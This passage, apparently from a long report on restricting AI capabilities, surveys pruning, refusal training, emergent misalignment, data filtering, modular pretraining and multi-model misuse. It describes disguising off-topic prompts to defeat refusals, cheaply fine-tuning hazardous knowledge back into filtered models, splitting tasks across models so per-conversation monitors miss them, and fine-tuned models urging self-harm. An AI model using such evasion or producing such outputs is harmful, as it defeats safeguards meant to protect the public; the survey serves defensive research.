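If a skill does require broad training, a developer could train a general model and then keep only the part needed. One method is pruning, which deletes some of a network's neurons. Michaud and colleagues score each neuron by how much removing it changes the network's error on the wanted task, then delete those with the lowest scores. This usually makes the network worse, so they retrain it briefly on the same task. The alternative is distillation, which trains a new, smaller model to match the probabilities the general model assigns to each possible answer.

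Pruning removes unwanted skills cleanly only if they use different neurons from the wanted ones. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity puzzles and tried to keep only one. Even after they had pruned as much as they could without losing skill at the first family, a little retraining often brought back some skill at the second. How entangled the two skills were in a network depended heavily on its random initialization.

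A group-sparsity penalty gave better results. It adds a term to the quantity that training tries to minimize:

error on the wanted task + λ × (sum of the sizes of all neurons),

where a neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared connection weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two neurons have squared weights that add up to 50. If they share this equally, each has a size of √25 = 5 and the total is 10. If one neuron has all of it, the total is √50, or about 7.1. The penalty therefore favours putting the necessary skill into a few neurons and shrinking the rest to nothing. After training with it, Michaud and colleagues could prune the parity networks further, and retraining no longer brought back the second family of puzzles.

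They then tried pruning on handwritten digits. The general network recognized all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and they wanted a small network that recognized even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning, with or without the penalty, needed less data than distillation or training from scratch to produce a network of a given size. Only aggressive pruning could consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

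For a more realistic test, Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and retrained it on files of Python code. They compared it with models trained from scratch on Python and others distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given model size and amount of data, the pruned models were much better at predicting Python. The group-sparsity penalty was less useful here than simply pruning and retraining. They describe these findings as tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings for each model size.

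The choice of which neurons to delete made little difference in the end. Random deletion did more damage at first, but after enough retraining, the randomly pruned models predicted Python about as well as the carefully pruned ones. If the model had stored its Python skill in a separate set of neurons, random deletion should have destroyed much of it and left a lasting gap. The result suggests that skills are spread through the network, or at least that this way of scoring neurons can't separate one skill from another.

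Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the Python models had lost their other skills, and they list this as a limitation. The pruned models are smaller, but they may still have many of those skills. A model that has lost half its neurons probably writes worse scam emails, but those emails might still fool people.

### Fine-tuning and refusal

Companies that want a specialist model usually take the cheaper option of fine-tuning a general model on their field or training it to refuse questions about anything else.

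Fine-tuning can make a model better in one field. *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026) further trained Qwen3-8B, a general model, on fitness and exercise. The model's score on one professional certification exam rose from 69.6 to 78.5, and on another from 51.6 to 56.8. But this kind of training adds knowledge and is not designed to remove any. The model may forget some unrelated things, but a developer can't rely on it to forget dangerous knowledge.

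One way to try to confine a model to one field is to make it refuse requests outside that field. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), a study from IBM, compared several methods of doing this. The researchers chose a set of permitted tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and tried to get the model to refuse everything else. Telling it to do so in the prompt was not enough. Fine-tuning it to output "I cannot answer that" worked well on familiar requests but often failed on new ones. In one test, a model trained to refuse mathematics and programming refused 95% of such requests but only 28% of other off-topic ones. A method called Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the model's internal processing of off-topic requests, raised these figures to 100% and 79%. Fine-tuning did much better when the training examples covered a wide variety of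 off-topic requests. None of the methods came close to perfect against people trying to get round them.

This kind of fine-tuning leaves the skill in place and changes only which requests the model applies it to. The model can satisfy the training by refusing to summarize, so nothing pushes it to lose the ability. Yunis and colleagues found signs of this inside the model, in that fine-tuning changed its internal representation of a request only near the end of the text, while Circuit Breakers changed it throughout. They think the shallow change leaves "cracks" that an attacker can exploit. *Steering to Say No* (2026) treats refusal as a configurable setting in models that process images and text, which would make little sense if refusing a subject meant no longer knowing it.

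Later work found that rewording an off-topic question to sound like part of an assistant's job can be enough to get an answer. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used prompts to turn general models into 21 single-purpose assistants, such as one for human resources and one for scheduling medical appointments. They asked each assistant general-knowledge questions, first directly and then reworded in this way. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

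| Model | Direct off-topic questions | Disguised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% |

These models are now more than a year old, and the best of them already did well. But Lei and colleagues found another disguise that got leading closed models to answer a coding question outside their role. One success could also make the next easier. After the human resources assistant running on Llama-3.3 had answered one disguised question, it refused only 53% of direct ones, down from 99.6%.

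Refusal is therefore useful for stopping a shopping assistant from doing people's homework, but it is weak protection against an adversary. The permission limits described earlier could protect a company better, because they don't depend on the model recognizing a disguised request.

### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single field can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then told some users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity, in reply to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained on secure code or insecure code presented as educational, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

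Later studies confirmed the effect but found it less common than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model on secure and insecure code and compared how it completed neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 described ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them. Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models were more susceptible, which is a problem for anyone who wants to narrow a strong model.

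Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, but found no training schedule that taught the narrow task equally well with less misalignment elsewhere. Stopping early may therefore leave the model slightly worse at its task.

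Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a harmful persona already present in the model, and others think the model picks up on the intent its examples imply. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that superficial features of the data, such as response length, could decide whether the effect seemed easy to reverse. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the largest comparison of datasets here, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of these, they also trained on the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no emergent misalignment.

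A company that fine-tunes its email assistant on accurate, honest replies is unlikely to make it malicious. It should worry more that the assistant will become less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reviews studies in which even fine-tuning for harmless purposes, including medicine, finance and law, weakened a model's safety training. A specialized model made this way could be more useful to a fraudster than the original, because it would have most of the same skills and be less likely to refuse.

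### Where narrow systems lead

The strongest narrow systems are models built for one field, not fine-tuned chatbots. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. AlphaFold is similarly well regarded in protein structure prediction.

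In medicine the evidence conflicts. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with tools made for doctors. The published version tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, as reported in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, while the clinical tools scored 89.6% and 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On realistic healthcare conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the clinical tools just over 60%. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that one referee thought the first version had "fundamental flaws" in its design.

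*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written them. The doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five criteria. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 25 percentage points higher than its share of losses.

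Most of the questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey, though the study's researchers were independent of the company. It emailed 12,000 doctors to get those 149. The lead on accuracy fell to 14 points on an outside set of questions. Feng and colleagues suggest that specialized tools do better on the kind of question their makers designed them for, and may do worse on others. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that there is little evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health. Both studies scored only medical answers, so OpenEvidence's success doesn't show that a model without other skills could do the same.

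Other comparisons in medicine are also mixed. On the *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests how well models can assess medical research papers, some medical models did no better than the general models they were built from. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialized models often did better on the types of medical scan they had trained for, but general models did better on rare types.

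General models have a clearer lead in scientific reasoning. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests how well models draw conclusions from images of experimental evidence and details of the experiment. Four science-specialized models averaged 25.0%, and 24 general ones averaged 37.3%. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports a larger gap in biology, between a general scientific model and a specialized one trained on the same underlying biological data. On a task about the fluorescence of proteins, the general model scored 78.1 and the specialized one 2.6. The general model was much larger, though, and its developers reworded the data to read more fluently, so its breadth may not explain the whole difference.

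### What separates the two kinds of field

Narrow systems tend to perform best where problems all have the same form and data is plentiful, as in predicting protein shapes. Hurricane forecasting is similar, since a model takes in measurements of the atmosphere and outputs a forecast that can soon be checked against the weather. General models tend to perform better where the work is varied, as in answering a company's email or a doctor's questions. A single question from a doctor might involve a drug interaction, a badly worded guideline and a patient who can't swallow tablets.

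This rule doesn't always hold. General models have beaten specialized ones at some versions of protein property prediction, a task that seems suited to a narrow system, and Anthropic found the same with its Mythos models. This may be partly because the general models are larger. Developers can spread the cost of a very large general model over millions of customers, but they have to recover the cost of a protein model from a much smaller market. A narrow model with the same budget might do better, but few fields could afford to build one.

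### Whether competition would tolerate the loss

Where narrow systems are already better than general ones, competition favours them and nobody has to give anything up to use them. They can also be competitive when they are slightly worse but much cheaper. A company that sorts a million emails a day has little use for a model that can explain quantum physics, and it may accept an occasional email in the wrong folder because a small pruned model costs less to run.

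The loss is harder to accept where a small advantage matters. A security team won't want to look for flaws with a weaker model than attackers have, and a laboratory that gives up 12 points on scientific reasoning may lose a discovery to its rivals. The company that narrows its system accepts the weaker performance, while much of the benefit goes to people the system might otherwise have harmed. Without liability rules like Aguirre's, or customers who demand narrow systems, most companies in such fields would probably choose the general model.

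Developers of general models specialize to some extent. In August 2026 no model led at everything, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Claude Fable 5 was best at fixing problems in large codebases, and GPT-5.6 Sol was best at long tasks on a command line. But both were general models, and customers could send each task to whichever did it better. Competition rewarded their developers for improving particular skills but gave them no reason to remove the others.

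Pruning and distillation would do little to change this, because both start from a general model that someone has to train and will probably want to keep. An adversary could still steal that model or find another way to use it. A developer unwilling to give up generality can instead try to remove a single hazardous subject, which would reduce performance far less if the removal lasts.

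## Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Vetting, monitoring and blocks stop working once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies. Removing a hazardous skill from an open-weight model still protects people, but only if an adversary can't easily train the skill back in. Lasting removal is also useful for private models, because their parameters may be stolen and because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have.

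Researchers first tried to remove hazardous knowledge from models that had already learned it. One well-known unlearning method, RMU, trains a model so that text on a hazardous subject produces near-random activity inside it, while changing its processing of other text as little as possible. After unlearning, models scored much worse on tests of the hazardous subject and about as well as before on everything else. But the knowledge usually came back within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each of which updates the model's parameters once. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the method that did best in IBM's tests of refusal. This suggests that unlearning mostly stops a model from using the knowledge rather than erasing it.

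### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering, which removes hazardous material before training so that the model never learns it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To build the filter, they had another model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could let harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

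The tests asked about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model had to rate each answer separately, and the filtered models did about as well as chance on it. Filtering had no measurable effect on the models' general knowledge.

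To imitate an adversary, the team then fine-tuned the models on the documents that had supplied the key terms, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of their knowledge of hazardous biology. However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of the models in short attacks in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that filtering's advantage could disappear or reverse after an easy change that left a model's outputs the same.

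Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. An agent that can search the web could therefore look up much of what its model never learned. The team points out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model, so the model might add little. But a novice who could find a paper might still need a model to explain it.

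Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model stopped it from answering the open-book questions, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. If a model stays on its developer's servers, its ability to use supplied information can be helpful, because the developer could train one filtered model for everybody and give only vetted users a database on the hazardous subject.

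Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact may appear in only a few documents. If they are right, filtering would do little to stop the fraudster, whose letters don't depend on rare facts.

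### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents from training data is wasteful. If an article about growing vegetables in water mentions a disease in one sentence, deleting the article also removes its information about vegetables. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the closely related subject of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

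A small classifier labelled each token in the training text as medical or not. It used the words on both sides of the token because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was never trained to predict them. In the stricter version, called token removal, they were also replaced with a meaningless placeholder.

The main measure was loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token of a text. With token removal, the largest model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. When Rathi and Radford asked open questions, one answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token removal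 made the model slightly worse at biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

Token removal also made the model easier to control. After training to refuse medical questions, this model refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model, and it still answered other questions. Rathi and Radford think this is because the model only has to separate subjects it has seen from one it hasn't. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

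Filtering lasted longer than unlearning when the models were retrained on medical articles. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the largest unlearned model, while the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. So the durability of filtering depends a good deal on how thorough the filter is. Even a small increase in the rate at which the classifier mislabelled tokens made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, though this somewhat weakens the model's other skills.

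Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. This is encouraging, but the largest model tested was tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter or from examples in its prompt.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering last longer by also training the model to be bad at the removed subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

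| Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression increased the amount of retraining needed about twentyfold, and its advantage grew with model size. All these figures are still far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The models were smaller and the subject was different, but the choice of test probably matters too. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, and a model may pick up their vocabulary and style long before it learns enough facts to pass an exam. A claim that a safeguard withstands retraining on some number of tokens therefore means little unless it specifies what the model had to relearn.

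### GRAM

Filtering gives a developer one model without the hazardous skill. A developer who also wants to serve virologists and security teams, as in a tiered release, would have to train a separate model for each capability profile. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which produce all the profiles in a single training run.

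Each layer of a standard language model contains a block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as part of a shared core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted field. In the main experiment, the fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module was a tenth the size of the block.

Models train on batches of text, and in GRAM the label on each batch determines which parts of the network it can change:

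1. A batch of general text passes through the core and updates it. In a fifth of these batches, one module chosen at random is also on and gets updated too. This teaches the core to work properly whether or not a module is running.
2. A batch of virology text passes through the core and the virology module. Training on it always updates the virology module but updates the core only about half the time. The other three modules are off and don't change.
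3. Batches from the other three fields work the same way, each with its own module.

After training, the operator chooses which modules to run. The output of each layer's block is

core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …,

where x is the input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Switching off the virology module removes its contribution and leaves the rest of the network as it was. The model then has to process virology text with only what the core has learned. A developer who publishes the model can delete the module first, so that people who download the model never receive it.

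The core learns some virology because half of the virology batches update it. Roland and colleagues allowed this because virology papers also contain knowledge useful elsewhere. In a smaller experiment, they found that updating the core more often improved the model's general performance, but the model also retained more of the restricted skill when they switched the module off.

### The compute ratio

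To measure how much of a skill remains, Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. They record the baseline's loss on each subject throughout its training, and then find the step at which it was as good as the model they are testing:

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the tested model's loss ÷ baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's own final loss.

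Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.53 on virology papers. A GRAM model might give these results:

| Model | Loss on virology | Baseline reached this loss at step | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.53 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| GRAM, virology module on | 2.54 | 95,000 | 0.95 |
| GRAM, virology module off | 2.66 | 60,000 | 0.60 |

Switching off the module raises the loss by only about 5%, but the baseline needed the last 40% of its training to lower its loss by that much. Loss falls more slowly as training continues, so a small difference near the end represents a lot of computation. The ratio is therefore more informative than the loss itself.

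Much of any virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which the core can predict without any knowledge of viruses, so a ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model has 60% of virology knowledge. The ratio also can't show whether the missing knowledge includes the facts an adversary would want.

### How well GRAM worked

The first test used two million short children's stories sorted by topic. Roland and colleagues gave four topics, including alien encounters, their own modules. They compared GRAM with models trained separately on filtered data and with an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. They also retrained each model briefly on the topics it was supposed to lack.

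| Method | Compute ratio on topics kept | On topics removed | On topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did almost exactly as well as filtering, while retraining nearly cancelled the effect of unlearning. In one sample story, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

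GRAM also roughly matched filtering in the experiment with virology and the other three technical fields, which used models with 800 million parameters. The experiment tested five capability profiles, one with general knowledge only and four that each added a single field. Filtering needed a full training run for each profile, while GRAM produced all five from one run and so used a fifth of the computing. The saving could be larger, because four modules allow 16 combinations and the model was just as good at virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module.

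GRAM has a further advantage when labels are missing. In a test where half the training text had no label, filtering left a compute ratio of 0.85 on the restricted fields, because unlabelled virology papers stayed in the training data. GRAM's ratio was 0.60. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialize in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. This could greatly help developers, who can't label everything on the internet correctly.

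They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and tested them with only the virology module on. As the models grew, they stayed close to the baseline on general text and virology but fell further behind it on the three fields that were switched off. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. The evidence is weaker for the two largest sizes, which the team trained only once. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score was also unexpectedly high, probably because of a change in the training procedure.

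Larger models also resisted retraining better, but this result is less impressive because the attack on them was much weaker relative to the training it was meant to replace. At every size, the attack used the same sample of about half a million tokens from each missing field. For the smallest model, that was about a fifth of the text the baseline had seen on the field, and for the largest it was about 0.2%. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used nearly 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues describe their attack as a model of a limited adversary and expect that one with much more data or computing power could recover some of the missing skill, as with filtered models.

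It isn't yet known whether GRAM works in the largest models, or whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Some skills may also be too closely connected to separate. Making a vaccine requires some of the same knowledge as making a biological weapon, so a core that is good at vaccine work may keep some knowledge of weapons even after the module is removed.

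### Eighty dollars of computing

Filtering is already used for open models in biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how long this kind of protection would last. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. For each size, they trained one model on all the data and others with viral proteins left out. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, and in total it removed about 5% of the data.

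Filtering worked as intended. It made the models worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. It also made the two largest models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The models performed about as well as before on other proteins. The largest model got worse mostly on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, so filtering didn't weaken the models equally on every dangerous virus.

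The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. Every size caught up with its unfiltered counterpart at filling in amino acids, and almost caught up at predicting mutations. The cost of computing rose with size but stayed low. The table gives the cost for the first of these tasks, assuming $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip:

| Parameters | Approximate cost of catching up |
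|---|---|
| 35 million | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Retraining made the models slightly worse on other proteins, but hardly enough to deter an adversary. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a single design, and measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to create a dangerous virus. Still, cheaper attacks than theirs may exist.

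Maiwald and colleagues applied similar arithmetic to *Deep Ignorance* and estimated that an adversary could reverse its safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported in that paper that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues took this as the total for all four fine-tuning runs, which would put one full run at about 10 chip-hours, or $50. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be $170. The estimate also assumes that one run would restore the missing knowledge, whereas *Deep Ignorance* describes the models as resistant to that much fine-tuning. But even a run ten times as long would cost only about $500 on the first reading, or $1,700 on the second.

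### Computing, data and skill

Filtering is called tamper-resistant because it withstands much more retraining than unlearning does. The retraining needed to undo it still costs only about as much as a pair of shoes. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could run a few thousand more for very little money. They expect an adversary's main obstacle to be data.

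The price of computing leaves out two other things the adversary needs, which are suitable data and the skill to use it:

| | Language model without hazardous biology | Protein model without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Probably less than $100 | $47 to $79 at 3 billion parameters |
| Data | Possibly tens of thousands of dollars, with help from experts | Mostly public |
| Skill | Fine-tuning, and judging which documents to use | Fine-tuning |

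The estimate for data comes from the documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, which other researchers had produced for more than $200,000. Those researchers chose fairly harmless material. Material that would teach someone to make a weapon might be harder to find, and a novice might not recognize it. But nobody has measured how good the data would have to be, so the cost could be much lower. An adversary can download most of the relevant viral protein sequences from public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding them from their calculation.

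A lack of fine-tuning skill is probably a weaker barrier than a lack of data. Some people who would misuse a model don't know how to fine-tune one, but they could hire someone who does or get a coding agent to help. Judging whether the retrained model's answers are correct is harder, because it requires knowledge of the subject.

Filtering therefore protects best against a novice who wants ready-made answers about a subject where good material is scarce. It does much less to stop a well-funded group with its own biologists, who could collect the data and check the results, but that group also has less to gain from the model because it already has much of the missing knowledge. The bigger worry is that somebody only has to restore the knowledge once and upload the retrained model, and a novice could then download it without paying for the computing or finding any data.

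One response is to control the data as well as the model. When Maiwald and colleagues left some families of viruses out of the training data, the models became worse mainly on those families. Evidently, the models couldn't learn much about a family from its relatives. Restricting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses could therefore make a missing skill harder to restore. It wouldn't affect data already in public databases, which adversaries can copy as easily as they can download a model.

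## Whether limited systems can be combined into a dangerous one

A model that lacks a hazardous skill can still help an adversary who gets the skill from another model. A model that has the skill but refuses harmful requests can also help, if the adversary can also use a weaker model that doesn't refuse. Developers mostly test their models one at a time, so they can easily miss harms that require two models.

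Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, describe the problem as a game with several turns. The adversary has a set of models M, a record of everything the models have produced so far, and a test r for success. On turn n, the adversary consults the record and picks a model mₙ and a prompt xₙ. The model returns

oₙ = mₙ(xₙ),

and the adversary wins if r(oₙ) = 1, which means the output is the harmful thing they wanted. If it isn't, the turn goes into the record and the adversary tries again, up to N times. When M contains only one model, this is the usual misuse test. Adding a second model changes the result only if it supplies something the first one can't. The adversary's own ability also has to be limited, because someone who could write the output unaided wouldn't need any of the models.

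### Pairs of models

In one experiment, the adversary wanted working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. Anthropic's three Claude 3 models nearly always refused to write them. Most of the five open-weight models nearly always complied, but several of them rarely succeeded. Jones and colleagues tried every pairing on 300 cases. These are the results with Claude 3 Opus, which never succeeded by itself:

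| Open-weight model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

The best-known result is for Llama 2 70B, whose success rate rose from about 3% alone to 43% when combined with Claude. But the gain depended heavily on which models were paired. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B each succeeded in about a quarter of cases alone, so it is hard to call them safe, and an adversary who had Mixtral gained little from adding Claude.

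Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming questions, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. No security expert checked the results. GPT-4 would have had to be wrong very often to produce a jump as large as Llama's, but the smaller differences in the table are less reliable.

Later models can be misused in the same way. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that an adversary who asked GPT-5 directly got correct answers to 1.3% of hazardous biology questions. The adversary got correct answers to about 51% by combining GPT-5 with a weak model that did little better than guessing on its own.

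*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a weaker model directed agents running on a stronger one. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises by itself, but solved between 36.7% and 40.0% of them when it directed GPT-5.2 agents, none of which saw the whole task. GPT-5.2 presumably supplied most of the skill, while the weaker model concealed the attack. A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds.

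Real attackers have used a similar approach. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign against thirty targets, dividing the work so that each part looked harmless. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### Tracking requests across accounts

A company that hosts its own model can look for a harmful task spread over many requests, most simply by reviewing each user's history. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues kept each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model judge them together. This raised one model's detection score from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by making their histories look more like those of ordinary users. The method also assumes that the company can trace all of an attacker's requests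 to one person.

The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model examines them together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught divided attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Its lead shrank as harmless traffic increased. The tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the ratio on a popular service is probably much higher.

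Better software also can't always tell an attacker from ordinary users. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a task. They might belong to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking, or to one person who puts the answers together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, point out that the company receives exactly the same requests in both cases. Any rule it uses to block them will therefore treat the strangers and the attacker alike.

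A company can provably do better if honest users keep recognizable accounts and attackers use new ones, because it can then be stricter with newcomers. But this advantage disappears if attackers can keep trying after a refusal. An attacker who learned from refusals succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed approach.

Sun and colleagues then tested ten defences on 91 tasks, mixed with more than 11,000 harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks, including one that had a perfect list of which piece each request would supply. The results are less encouraging than those for the 2026 monitor partly because honest users also make the requests the attacker made, so similarity between requests was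 little help in detecting attacks.

According to Sun and colleagues, information or control from outside the conversation would help, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for each new identity, or limits on how people can use the answers. The vetting programmes for restricted models already provide some of this. An organization with 75 named users can spread requests across far fewer identities than a member of the public who can keep opening accounts. But if an adversary uses models from two companies, each company sees only part of the record, and if the adversary runs a model on their own computer, no one else has a record at all.

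### Open-weight models and the time a restriction buys

In the experiments above, the model that complied with harmful requests was always open-weight, because no company can refuse the request, close the account or see what the adversary does with the output. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says the size of the largest open-weight models offers some protection, because they take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so mainly well-resourced groups can misuse them. But the most successful pair in the table used Mistral 7B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop.

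How long a restriction on a closed model stays useful depends on how far open-weight models lag behind it. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If a closed model acquires a new hacking skill in January, an open-weight model would have it between April and the following January. Until then, vetting users keeps the skill from people who can't get approval.

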